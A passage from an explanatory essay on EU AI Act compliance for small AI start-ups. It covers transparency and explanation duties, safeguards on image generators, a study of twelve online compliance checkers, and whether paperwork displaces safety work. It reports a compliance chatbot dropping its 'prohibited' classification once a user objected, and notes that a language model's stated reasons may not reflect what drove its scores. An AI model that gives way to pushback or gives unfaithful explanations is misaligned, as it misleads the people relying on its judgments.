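Nothing in the table requires a company to examine a model's activations. A notice that says "You are chatting with an AI" takes one line of text. A company can mark content and keep logs with ordinary software.

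Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The start-up planned to meet this requirement by improving its API documentation and showing users how reliable a piece of content was and where it came from. Its products aren't high-risk, so no regulator has had to decide whether that would be enough, and future standards may be more specific.

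Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. Suppose a twelve-person start-up sells software that ranks job applicants, and an employer uses the ranking to reject one of them. The rejected applicant can ask the employer what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The employer might answer that the software scored her low on warehouse experience and that a recruiter read only the top 20 applications.

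The start-up has to make such an answer possible, and the answer should be true. If a language model produces both the score and the reason, the reason may have had little to do with the score. The start-up can check this without looking inside the model by adding warehouse experience to the application and seeing whether the score rises. For a model that scores applicants from a table of figures, it could use SHAP or choose a transparent model. Probes or SAEs might reveal an influence that nobody thought to test, such as the applicant's age, but the Act doesn't require them.

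Companies can easily get a different impression from the German guide. In a passage on why companies need explainable AI, it states that the Act explicitly demands transparency. But the guide defines transparency as documenting and disclosing relevant information about a system, and defines explainability separately. A hurried reader could conclude that the law requires SHAP, install it, and file the charts to show compliance.

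EU law comes closest to naming alignment tools in its ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A start-up with an image editor can break it unintentionally if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the product lacks reasonable safeguards. The amendment's preamble lists refusal training, guardrails on prompts and content filters among the possible safeguards. Adequate safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, so a start-up that installs a guardrail and never tests it risks failing to comply.

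### Twelve online compliance checkers

A company without a lawyer may turn to a free website to find out which duties apply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 such tools and studied 12 in detail. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material such as test results. One of the tools had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

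Ten of the 12 tools covered both prohibited practices and the classification of high-risk systems. Far fewer covered what a company must do once it knows its system is high-risk. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, whose requirements include risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. None of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covered any of these articles.

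Tao and colleagues also ran six invented cases through the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may". Some hedging is appropriate because the answer can depend on facts the tool doesn't have, but the reports often didn't identify the missing fact. Of the 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", 168 were not instructions, and most of those only stated a duty. One case was a chatbot for an online shop, much like the furniture assistant. A report on it stated that the user must follow the transparency obligations in Article 50 but gave no procedure for doing so.

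None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. One chatbot wrongly classed a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classed the same system as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed a system's classification from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected.

Such a checker is useful if the recruitment start-up learns from it that its product is high-risk and starts keeping logs. Using it is box-ticking if no result would change the founder's plans, for example if he keeps rewording his answers until the verdict is "low risk" and then saves that page for investors. Tao and colleagues warn about both honest mistakes and this kind of manipulation, and think the tools can create a false sense of compliance. They recommend using the tools only for a first orientation.

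The study's coverage figures show which articles a tool deals with, but not whether it deals with them correctly. A tool meant only to classify a system also does its job even if it goes no further. The team selected the tools in September 2025, so some may have improved since.

### Does paperwork crowd out real work?

Critics of formal compliance argue that it takes time a team could spend making its product safer. After a session designed to show them the benefits of governance, seven of the eight people at the start-up's workshop agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for limited time and resources. Suppose a shop sends the furniture company a questionnaire with 80 questions. At ten minutes each, the answers take more than 13 hours. In that time the programmer could check a probe against a word-counting classifier and test her steering vector on ordinary customers,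 with some hours left.

But this argument holds only if she would have spent the time on safety. If she would otherwise have built a new feature, the questionnaire delays the feature and the assistant is no less safe. In the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed, the project teams hardly discussed responsible AI, so there was little such work for the templates to displace.

A finished form can also end discussion, which could do more harm than the lost hours. Once a form on file rates the privacy risk as low, a colleague who worries about addresses has to argue against a document. Some of the companies that Hopkins and Booth studied were similarly reassured by having a person make the final decision. The studies of compliance don't measure how often forms end discussion.

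Defenders of formal compliance reply that it gives a team habits, records and a budget that the team can later use for real work. The start-up's logs are a good example. An auditor can use them to see what the system did, and one engineer reported that when a customer complained, the team could now trace exactly what had happened. The workshop also led to a 12-month plan, with its tasks in the same system as the developers' other work. Several of Balayn and colleagues' participants were volunteering to tackle harms on top of their normal jobs. A legal duty would give people like them a reason to ask for paid time.

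This case is weaker than it looks because the start-up already wanted the logging tool, though the Act may have sped up the decision. At Nahar and colleagues' organisation, months of templates and coaching had produced no visible habit among the data scientists, and people there may have learned mainly how to fill in templates quickly.

This evidence suggests that compliance work is most likely to be useful later when it produces something the team would consult anyway, such as a log or a set of test conversations. It is least likely to help when it produces a product description that only an outsider will read. Such a description can still be worth writing if the outsider might refuse the product, but the benefit then depends on how carefully they read it. These conclusions are tentative because only one of the organisations in these studies was clearly a small team, and it had volunteered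 for the extra work.

The five could mark which of the shop's 80 questions might lead them to change the assistant if answered honestly. "How do you test for disclosure of personal data?" is one, if their 300 conversations don't yet include polite strangers. They should answer those questions first, while there is still time to act on the answers, and write down beforehand what result would delay the next release. They can answer the rest truthfully and quickly, and reuse the text when the next shop asks.
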